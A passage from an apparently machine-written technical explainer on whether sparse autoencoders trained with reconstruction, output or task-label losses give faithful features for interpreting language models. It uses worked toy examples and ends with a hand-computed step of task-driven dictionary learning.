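# Whether task-supervised sparse dictionaries yield faithful features for interpreting language models

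## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for a feature to be faithful

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few directions from a learned set, called its dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, treat each direction as a candidate for something the model represents, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Most SAEs learn their dictionary by reconstructing activations. Some newer ones learn it partly or wholly from the model's output or from the answers to a chosen classification task, so that the directions matter more to what the model does. Such a dictionary may or may not also give a true account of how the model does it, and it can meet one definition of "true account" without meeting another.

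### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. A transformer converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. The model's activations are the numbers these parts produce on a particular text.

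*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main channel through the model as a residual stream. At each position, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back, so anything one layer passes to a later one goes through the stream. Space in the stream is limited. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Halfway up a fifty-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. The stream's coordinates also have no special meaning, because one could rotate the space and every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

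### Superposition

The coordinates of an MLP layer, its neurons, have a special status because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. This gave researchers some hope of interpreting neurons one at a time. In language models this seldom works, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the leading explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. The paper tentatively defines a feature as, roughly, a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

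A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two of them are seldom active together and interference causes little error. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These results come from small networks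 trained on synthetic data, and it is much less clear how far the geometry carries over to real language models.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller case that can be solved by hand. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive *h* signals the first feature and a negative *h* the second. This reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel and *h* is 0, just as when neither is present. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. The best purely linear reading never recovers more than half, however rare the features are, so unpacking superposition takes a nonlinear step.

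Shi and colleagues caution that neurons responding to several features do not prove superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions, it may be possible to work back from many activations to the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, posed this as a problem of sparse dictionary learning: assume that each activation is a weighted sum of unknown feature vectors with few nonzero weights, and look for a dictionary that contains a close match to every one of those vectors. An SAE is an inexpensive way to attempt it. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling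 and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here *x* is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *z* has one entry for each hidden unit, or latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in *x*. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the corresponding latent's value sets how much of that direction is added to the reconstruction. The term "latent" distinguishes the SAE's hidden unit from the model feature it is supposed to represent, because the method still has to establish whether the two match.

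With so many latents available, good reconstruction by itself is cheap, so training also has to limit how many are active. The usual measure is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Minimising L0 exactly is computationally intractable, and the traditional substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

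A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but worsens the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues hold the dictionary directions at a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking *z* and lengthening the directions to compensate. Even so, the penalty depends on how large an activation is as well as whether it is present, so it pulls correct activations toward zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect on a toy model with known features. Refitting only the magnitudes of the active latents in an L1-trained SAE, without changing which latents were active, raised those magnitudes by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of the SAE's reconstruction gap.

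The other common method, TopK, does without a penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})).$$

The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing *k*. The same refitting changed the magnitudes in Bal's TopK SAE by only 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a successful result, a latent that was active on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream weakened the prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction, as expected if the model uses the latent for possessives and words like "let's".

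### Three training losses

SAEs fall into three families according to what the loss compares. Reconstruction-only training compares the activation with its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity}.$$

End-to-end training, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, puts the reconstruction in place of the activation, runs the frozen remainder of the model, and compares the resulting output distribution $\hat{y}$ with the original *y*:

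$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \text{sparsity}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Task-supervised training adds the error of a small classifier *g* that predicts a label *c* from some of the latents. In ClassifSAE, the version by Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, the whole loss is

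$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{CE}(g(z_{\text{class}}), c) + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE, CE is the cross-entropy (the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability), and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ discourages latents that are active on too many of the inputs.

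The KL term is an output loss, and the classifier's error is a label loss. Both are downstream losses because training measures them after the dictionary's own layer. The output loss covers the probability of every possible next token, and its gradient comes back through the language model's later layers, so a direction lowers this loss only if those layers respond to it. The label loss covers one answer out of a handful of classes, and its gradient comes through *g*, which is not part of the language model. Le Bail and colleagues train the SAE on stored activations and stored answers, without loading the language model. A latent that helps *g* predict the answer therefore lowers the label loss whether or not the language model uses it.

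The source of the labels also matters. Le Bail and colleagues use the labels that the language model itself predicted, including its mistakes, which at least trains the dictionary on the model's own decisions. Training on correct answers from an outside source could teach it features that don't reflect those decisions, because a model can encode the right answer internally and still give the wrong one. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model picked the wrong candidate out of about fifty, a linear classifier trained on its final-layer residual stream still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

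### Kinds of faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" for at least three properties of a dictionary:

- Output faithfulness: the model behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activation.
- Pathway faithfulness: the later layers also compute the same things on the way to that output.
- Descriptive faithfulness: a latent stands for a variable that the unmodified model uses, and intervening on it has the effects its description predicts.

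Unlike output and pathway faithfulness, which apply to the reconstruction as a whole, descriptive faithfulness applies to each latent separately. It is also the most demanding of the three. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, with the top level for accounts that correctly predict the results of interventions they were not fitted to.

Functional relevance is a separate property, namely how much a latent matters to the model's output or to a chosen task. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. This definition doesn't require a correct description of the feature, so a latent can matter a great deal even if its description is wrong. An accurately described latent can also have no bearing on the task.

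To illustrate these differences, suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and its activation at some layer holds three numbers. The first, *s*, is 1 when the wording is favourable and 0 otherwise. The second, *t*, is 1 when the text mentions a five-star rating, and it agrees with *s* on 95% of reviews. The third, *u*, is 0 on every real review. The next layer has two neurons, one that copies *s* and one that copies *u*, and no later computation depends on *t*. The model answers "positive" when the sum of the two neurons exceeds one half.

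A latent that tracks *t* predicts the model's answer 95% of the time, so a label loss would favour it. Yet deleting it changes no answers, because the model never uses the rating. A second dictionary reconstructs the activation (*s*, *t*, *u*) as (0, *t*, *s*), which moves the favourable-wording signal into a neuron that is idle in the real model. Every answer stays the same, so output faithfulness is perfect, but pathway faithfulness fails, and a loss computed only from outputs would not detect the failure. A third dictionary could assign one latent to each distinct activation. Its reconstruction is exact and every later layer computes what it did before, but no single latent stands for *s*. One means "favourable wording with a five-star rating" and another "favourable wording without one", although this distinction has no effect downstream. Gao and colleagues point out that optimising for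 reconstruction and sparsity leads toward this limit if the dictionary can grow without bound, since an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input can reconstruct perfectly and have no interesting structure.

Trained networks show the same gaps. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A separate classifier could still predict the tense of new sentences from the encoders' representations with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on encoders trained on ordinary data. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors.

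These were older and simpler networks, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in a modern chat model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It used a linear classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. It ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions aligned with the classifier, and separately by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting latents that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while deleting an equal number that ranked high only on alignment with the classifier flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The classifier therefore picked out some latents that the model uses, along with many that it barely uses.

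An intervention that works can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses an edit much like the empty slot in the film-review model. The edited direction combined a component that correlates with a concept but is disconnected from the output with a normally dormant component that does affect the output. The edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that the model had not been using. Conversely, a feature that the model uses can look dispensable when a second pathway carries the same information.

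Descriptive faithfulness can fail even between the encoder and decoder of one SAE. In Bal's toy model, some latents had a decoder direction that matched a true feature almost exactly but were never active when the feature was present. This happened for 17 of 22 matched features in a poorly trained SAE and for 2 of 22 in a good one. Bal traces the two cases in the good SAE to features stored as opposites along one axis, as in $h = f_1 - f_2$. The usual matching score ignores sign, so one latent can count as a match for both features, even though a latent that can't be negative can be active for only one of them.

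Each training loss leaves a different aspect of faithfulness unconstrained. Squared reconstruction error would guarantee both output and pathway faithfulness if it reached zero, but in practice some error always remains, and the loss weighs it by size, regardless of whether later layers respond to it. The output loss reflects that response but does not constrain the pathway to the output. Braun and colleagues recognised this risk and tried to reduce it with an extra penalty at later layers. The label loss constrains neither the output nor the pathway, so faithfulness in both depends on the reconstruction term used with it. The output and label losses both optimise for functional relevance more directly than reconstruction does, but it remains to be settled whether either does so at the expense of output, pathway or descriptive faithfulness.

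## Reconstruction-only training and what it leaves out

Reconstruction-only training uses the language model only as a source of activations. After recording the activations at one layer, a researcher could delete every later layer and still get the same SAE. Any match between the dictionary and what those layers use must therefore come from the activations alone.

### One training step

Training begins by running a large amount of text through the model and recording its activations at the chosen layer. Tokens from the same text tend to have similar activations, so researchers shuffle them to mix many texts in each batch. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cross-Layer TopK* how they did this for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba. They sampled 512 positions from each text, put them in a buffer with room for 163,840, and drew 8,192 at random for each batch, topping up the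 buffer before the next draw.

The SAE encodes and decodes each activation in the batch, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the error $e = x - \hat{x}$. In a TopK SAE under plain gradient descent, an active latent with value $z_i$, encoder weights $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ changes as follows, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + 2\eta\, z_i\, e, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + 2\eta\,(d_i \cdot e)(x - b_{\text{pre}}).$$

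An active latent's decoder direction $d_i$ moves toward the error, which is the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed. Its encoder weights change so that the latent responds more strongly to similar activations if $d_i$ points along the error, and less strongly if $d_i$ points against it. Inactive latents don't change, so some never become active, and many researchers add an auxiliary loss to revive them.

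In practice, training averages these changes over a batch and uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens and reset every decoder direction to unit length after each step. He, Wang and colleagues used batches of 20,480 for a set of SAEs on Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

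### Why squared error favours high variance

If the decoder directions are perpendicular, a latent with value *z* reduces the squared error by $z^2$. A feature that is present on a fraction *p* of tokens, with strength *a*, therefore reduces it by about $pa^2$ per token on average. Gao and colleagues use this quantity, the average squared activation, to estimate how much a latent matters for reconstruction. By this measure, one feature with strength 10 on 1% of tokens matters as much as 2,500 features that each have strength 2 on 0.01% of tokens. Because the measure doesn't account for later layers, two dictionaries with equal squared error can differ in how well they preserve the information those layers use.

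Squared error is still a good guide to behaviour among SAEs that differ only in their number of latents. When Gao et al. held L0 fixed and varied that number, the damage to the model's predictions followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relationship weakens when L0 or the layer varies. He et al. compared SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The variance explained differed little, but the language model generally predicted text better with reconstructions from the SAEs with the higher target. In GPT-2 small, Gao et al. found that substituting reconstructions did more damage at each successive layer, even though the relative error fell in the last two.

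At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. SAEs reconstruct it with unusually low relative error, but replacing it with the reconstruction hurts predictions more than doing so elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suspect that attention layers at later tokens depend on this large component. A vector ten times as long would count a hundred times as much in a raw squared error, so Gao and colleagues scale every activation to unit length before training. Zhuo and colleagues instead discard any position whose activation is more than 20 times the average length, which is almost always a first token.

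### A three-coordinate example

A small calculation shows what each loss would keep. Suppose an activation has three independent coordinates with mean zero and variances 9, 1 and 4. The model's output is the second coordinate. A human label tracks the third, which does not affect the output. The dictionary has one direction, and its latent is always active and can be negative, so sparsity plays no role and training reduces to principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance. For simplicity, the output loss (with weight *b*) and the label loss (with weight *g*) are also squared errors.

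| Coordinate kept | Reconstruction error | Output error | Label error | Total with output loss | Total with label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 + *b* | 5 + 4*g* |
| Second | 13 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 13 + 4*g* |
| Third | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 + *b* | 10 |

Training on reconstruction alone keeps the first coordinate, which leaves an error of 5 and loses all of the output's variance. Adding the output loss makes training keep the second coordinate instead when *b* exceeds 8, because 5 + *b* is then greater than 13. Adding the label loss instead makes training keep the third when *g* exceeds 1.25, because 5 + 4*g* is then greater than 10, but the output is still lost.

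The table compares only the three axes, but no tilted direction does better. Both combined losses are weighted squared errors,

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2\big],$$

with weights (1, 1 + *b*, 1) for the output loss and (1, 1, 1 + *g*) for the label loss. Multiplying each coordinate by $\sqrt{w_i}$ turns the problem into ordinary principal component analysis on coordinates with variances

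$$(9,\; 1+b,\; 4) \quad \text{or} \quad (9,\; 1,\; 4(1+g)).$$

The rescaled coordinates are still independent, so the best direction is the axis with the largest variance. The best direction changes when 1 + *b* > 9 or 4(1 + *g*) > 9, which gives the same thresholds. The label threshold also stays the same if a separate linear predictor takes the latent as input, much as the classifier does in task-supervised training.

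The label loss needs less weight because the third coordinate has more variance than the second. Keeping the third instead of the first adds 5 to the reconstruction error, compared with 8 for keeping the second, and the weighted label loss then falls by 4 instead of 1 per unit of weight. In a dictionary trained partly on reconstruction, a label that follows a high-variance coordinate the model doesn't use can therefore be easier to capture than the model's own output.

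Adding a second direction would not be enough to preserve the output. Reconstruction would keep the first and third coordinates, and the output loss would still need a weight above 3 for the second coordinate to replace the third. The result also depends on scale. If the model stored the second coordinate at four times its size and the next layer divided it by four, the outputs would not change, but the coordinate's variance would be 16 and reconstruction alone would keep it.

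Real SAEs have many more latents than this, and sparsity limits how many can be active on each input. When the limit is loose, a solution like the example's can reappear. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with 512 active latents per token learned many latents that were active on a large share of inputs and were noticeably less interpretable.

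### How large the gap was on GPT-4

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. To measure what reconstruction lost, they ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations. By the usual metric, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance, but the language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

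The two figures differ because they use different yardsticks. The customary score is

$$\frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H},$$

where *H* is the model's normal loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ its loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the text so far, which makes $H_0$ very high, and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the distance. The compute figure compares the damaged model with other working language models. Their loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss cancels a great deal of training.

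As an invented example, suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then corresponds to a loss of 2.18. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.04, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.19. The 0.18 increase is less than 2% of the gap between the normal and zeroed losses, but it is nearly as large as the increase from cutting training compute by 90%.

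The 10% figure describes one SAE and is not a limit on the method, since Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their largest SAE to convergence. The customary score is still used, for example in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). It works for ranking SAEs at the same layer of the same model, where *H* and $H_0$ are fixed, but its absolute value is a poor measure of how much behaviour an SAE has preserved.

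### The unexplained remainder

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much variance public SAEs leave unexplained on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small open models. The TopK SAEs left 6 to 17% unexplained, and two ReLU SAEs left 17 and 22%.

Other measurements come from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that read the residual stream at each layer and reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues report 27% for Qwen3-8B-Base, with an average of 10 active latents per layer. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. In a version that gave every layer the same number of active latents, layers 15 to 19 each left more than 40%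 unexplained.

Part of the reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the activation. In the three-coordinate example, a dictionary that keeps only the first coordinate has the error (0, $x_2$, $x_3$), which is an exact linear function of the activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map from the activation predicted between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAEs were missing large linear subspaces. In the middle layers, widening the SAEs at the same L0 mainly shrank the part of the error that the map could predict and left the rest roughly constant. Both parts increased the model's cross-entropy in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise.

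How much linear structure an SAE misses depends partly on its training data. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller reconstruction error on Gemma-2-9b than Google's general-purpose SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. Narrowing the training data can therefore make a dictionary more relevant to a domain, even when it is still trained only for reconstruction.

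Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raised cross-entropy more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the effect disappeared when the errors were compared with changes along the difference between two real activations. The errors may therefore be no worse than other changes in directions where activations naturally vary.

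Circuit analysis represents what a dictionary fails to reconstruct as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly input tokens, active latents and the output affect one another on a given prompt. Without correction, their best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, excluding the easiest ones. They therefore add whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position as an error node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on the prompt being analyzed, because the error terms are specific to that prompt.

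Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a causal trace ends when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a disguised request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Two scores measure how much of a graph avoids error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens without passing through an error node. Over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues obtained an average completeness of 0.902 but a replacement score of only 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give similar values, 0.80 and 0.61, for one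 representative graph.

Replacement scores don't depend only on reconstruction error. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction (32% unexplained) had the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active latents. A high score also doesn't show that the latents are better units than the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from small numbers of MLP neurons on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

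Error nodes in an attribution graph have no inputs, so the graph's predictions of an intervention's effect hold the error fixed. Li found that the error in TopK SAEs changes. Setting one latent to zero usually caused some latents in the next layer's SAE to switch on or off. Decoding these switches typically gave a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

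Li then tested the effect of holding the reconstruction error fixed, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. A method that predicted the new latent values fairly well was less accurate at predicting the model's output than simply assuming that the intervention had no effect, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.237. The cause is the abrupt switching of TopK latents, but such switching accounted for very little of the change in two ReLU SAEs. For TopK SAEs, an accurate description of the latents can still misrepresent the model if it omits the reconstruction error.

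### The case for reconstruction

Reconstruction doesn't require choosing a task in advance, so one dictionary can be used for questions that nobody had in mind during training. Gao and colleagues tested whether such a dictionary also contains features that people would look for. For each of 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, they trained a small classifier on every latent separately and kept the best one. For their GPT-4 SAEs, these classifiers improved during SAE training, although the SAEs never saw a label, and outperformed classifiers trained on individual coordinates of the residual stream. This shows that the information is available in single latents, but not that the model uses it.

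Squared error also ties the code to the model's own activations. In the three-coordinate example, the reconstruction (1000, $x_2$, −7) has zero output loss but would have an enormous squared error. Rotating the space leaves squared error unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the stream's arbitrary axes. Ameisen and colleagues also constrain their transcoder to match the model's activations, training it to reconstruct every layer's MLP output instead of only the final output. They hope this makes the transcoder more likely to use the same mechanisms as the model, though they note that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee this on other inputs. In their tests, interventions on the replacement model and the original model had fairly similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers.

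Even so, reconstruction and sparsity do not determine a unique dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung examined the inner product between each latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction. In standard SAEs, this value is close to one for many latents but near zero for a substantial group, which they conjecture are uninterpretable artefacts. The inner product correlated modestly with automated interpretability scores (0.32). Forcing it to equal one for every latent generally improved reconstruction and made SAEs trained from different random starting points more alike. This constraint therefore removes some of the freedom that reconstruction leaves, without adding a downstream loss to training.

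*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) argues that reconstruction mainly serves to prevent two failures and has no value for its own sake. If a latent collapses and stops responding, the reconstruction gets worse, which should push training to revive it. If two latents are redundant, the sparsity penalty discourages using both. To prevent these failures without a decoder, Oursland uses one term that penalises latents whose values hardly vary and another that penalises correlations between latents. A third term rewards having at least one latent that matches each input well.

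Oursland tested this on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using 64 latents. With only the matching term, all 64 died. Adding the variance term kept them all alive but made them nearly identical, and adding the correlation term reduced a measure of redundancy from 1,875 to 29. A linear classifier trained on the latents identified digits with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard SAE and about 92% for the raw pixels.

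The experiment shows that useful features can emerge without reconstruction, at least on a simple dataset. It used fewer latents than input dimensions, so it did not test superposition, and there was no language model whose computation the latents could describe. The claim that reconstruction revives collapsed latents is also doubtful for TopK SAEs, because the squared error, however large, does not update an inactive latent. A decoder is also useful for interpretability because it produces a reconstruction that researchers can put back into the model. Oursland's method has no trained decoder, and using the encoder's weights instead gave a reconstruction error of 0.143, compared with 0.026 for the standard SAE. Without an adequate reconstruction, researchers could not test output or pathway faithfulness.

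## Task-driven dictionary learning before language models

Researchers tuned sparse dictionaries to labels well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In image and audio processing, researchers usually aimed to rebuild a signal from a few learned directions, called atoms. The weights on the atoms form the signal's code, the counterpart of an SAE's latents. Some researchers fed these codes to classifiers and found that classification improved if the labels also shaped the dictionary. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010) gave this idea a general form in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, with one optimisation problem nested inside another.

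### The inner and outer problems

The inner problem finds the code of a signal *x* under a dictionary *D*, whose columns are the atoms:

$$\alpha^\star(x, D) = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|\alpha\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\alpha\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Statisticians call an L1 penalty combined with a squared penalty the elastic net. When $\lambda_2$ is positive, the problem has exactly one solution, and a small change in the signal or the dictionary changes it only slightly. Atoms have length at most 1, for the same reason that SAE training limits the length of decoder directions.

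The outer problem chooses the dictionary and a classifier together:

$$\min_{D,\,W}\; \mathbb{E}_{y,x}\big[\ell_s(y, W, \alpha^\star(x, D))\big] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2.$$

Here *y* is the label or other target, *W* contains the classifier's weights, $\ell_s$ is the prediction loss, and the last term discourages large weights. The outer problem does not include the reconstruction error, which matters only because it determines the code each signal receives. A dictionary that reconstructs badly is therefore a good solution if its codes predict well. Mairal and colleagues' simpler baseline learns the dictionary from reconstruction alone and uses labels only to train the classifier.

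### The gradient and the algorithm

Gradient descent on *D* requires knowing how the prediction loss changes as the dictionary changes the codes. Let $\Lambda$ be the active set, the indices of the code's nonzero entries, and let $s_\Lambda$ hold their signs. As long as the active set and signs stay the same, the code has an explicit formula:

$$\alpha^\star_\Lambda = (D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}(D_\Lambda^\top x - \lambda_1 s_\Lambda).$$

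Differentiating it gives the gradient of the expected prediction loss,

$$\nabla_D = \mathbb{E}\big[-D\beta^\star\alpha^{\star\top} + (x - D\alpha^\star)\beta^{\star\top}\big],$$

where $\beta^\star$ is zero outside the active set and

$$\beta^\star_\Lambda = (D_\Lambda^\top D_\Lambda + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\alpha_\Lambda}\ell_s.$$

The last factor is the derivative of the prediction loss with respect to each active entry of the code. The inverse matrix accounts for overlap, because changing one atom also changes the code entries of active atoms that are not perpendicular to it. An atom that is inactive on a signal gets no update from that signal, like an inactive latent in a TopK SAE.

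The code is not differentiable everywhere. With one atom *d* of length 1 and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the code stays at zero until $d \cdot x$ reaches $\lambda_1$ and then rises steadily, so its slope jumps at the threshold. The outer objective is still differentiable because it is an average over signals. As a simpler example, suppose *u* is a random quantity with a continuous distribution. For each *u*, $\max(u - \theta, 0)$ has a kink at $\theta = u$, but the average over *u* has slope $-P(u > \theta)$, which changes continuously with $\theta$.

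The proof by Mairal and colleagues follows the same reasoning. When the dictionary changes by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the active set can change only for signals close to a threshold, which have a total probability of order $\varepsilon$. The code of each such signal also changes by at most order $\varepsilon$, so together they contribute only about $\varepsilon^2$ to the change in the objective, too little to affect its derivative. The proof assumes bounded signals with a continuous density, a smooth prediction loss and a positive $\lambda_2$. Mairal and colleagues still set $\lambda_2$ to zero in most of their experiments without trouble, but when the task was to recover image patches from a few measurements, training converged only with a positive value.

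The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with an exact sparse-coding step:

1. Learn a dictionary by reconstruction alone, then fit a classifier to its codes.
2. Draw a batch of labelled signals (Mairal and colleagues used 200).
3. Solve the inner problem for each signal to find its code.
4. Read off each active set and compute $\beta^\star$.
5. Move *D* and *W* a small step against their gradients.
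6. Shrink any atom longer than 1 back to length 1, and return to step 2.

The step size stays constant for the first tenth of the iterations and then falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the iteration number. In the later slides *Backpropagation Rules for Sparse Coding*, Mairal presents the gradient as a backpropagation rule, the kind of rule that carries a loss back through the layers of a neural network.

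### One step by hand

Suppose the dictionary has a single atom *d* = (1, 0), the signal is *x* = (2, 1), $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$. The classifier multiplies the code by a weight of 1, the target is 1, and the prediction loss is half the squared error.

The code is $d \cdot x - \lambda_1 = 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. The reconstruction is therefore (1.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 1) and a squared reconstruction error of 1.25. The prediction is also 1.5, so it is too high by 0.5 and the prediction loss is 0.125. Because the atom has length 1, $\beta$ is simply the slope of the prediction loss, 0.5. The gradient for the atom is

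$$-d\beta\alpha + (x - d\alpha)\beta = (-0.75,\, 0) + (0.25,\, 0.5) = (-0.5,\, 0.5).$$

A step of size 0.1 against this gradient moves the atom to (1.05, −0.05), and rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.999, −0.048). The table compares this result with a step of the same size on the inner problem's loss, whose gradient is $-(x - d\alpha)\alpha = (-0.75, -1.5)$.

| | Atom | Code | Prediction loss | Squared reconstruction error |
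|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1.500 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| After a prediction step | (0.999, −0.048) | 1.450 | 0.101 | 1.45 |
| After a reconstruction step | (0.990, 0.138) | 1.619 | 0.192 | 0.76 |

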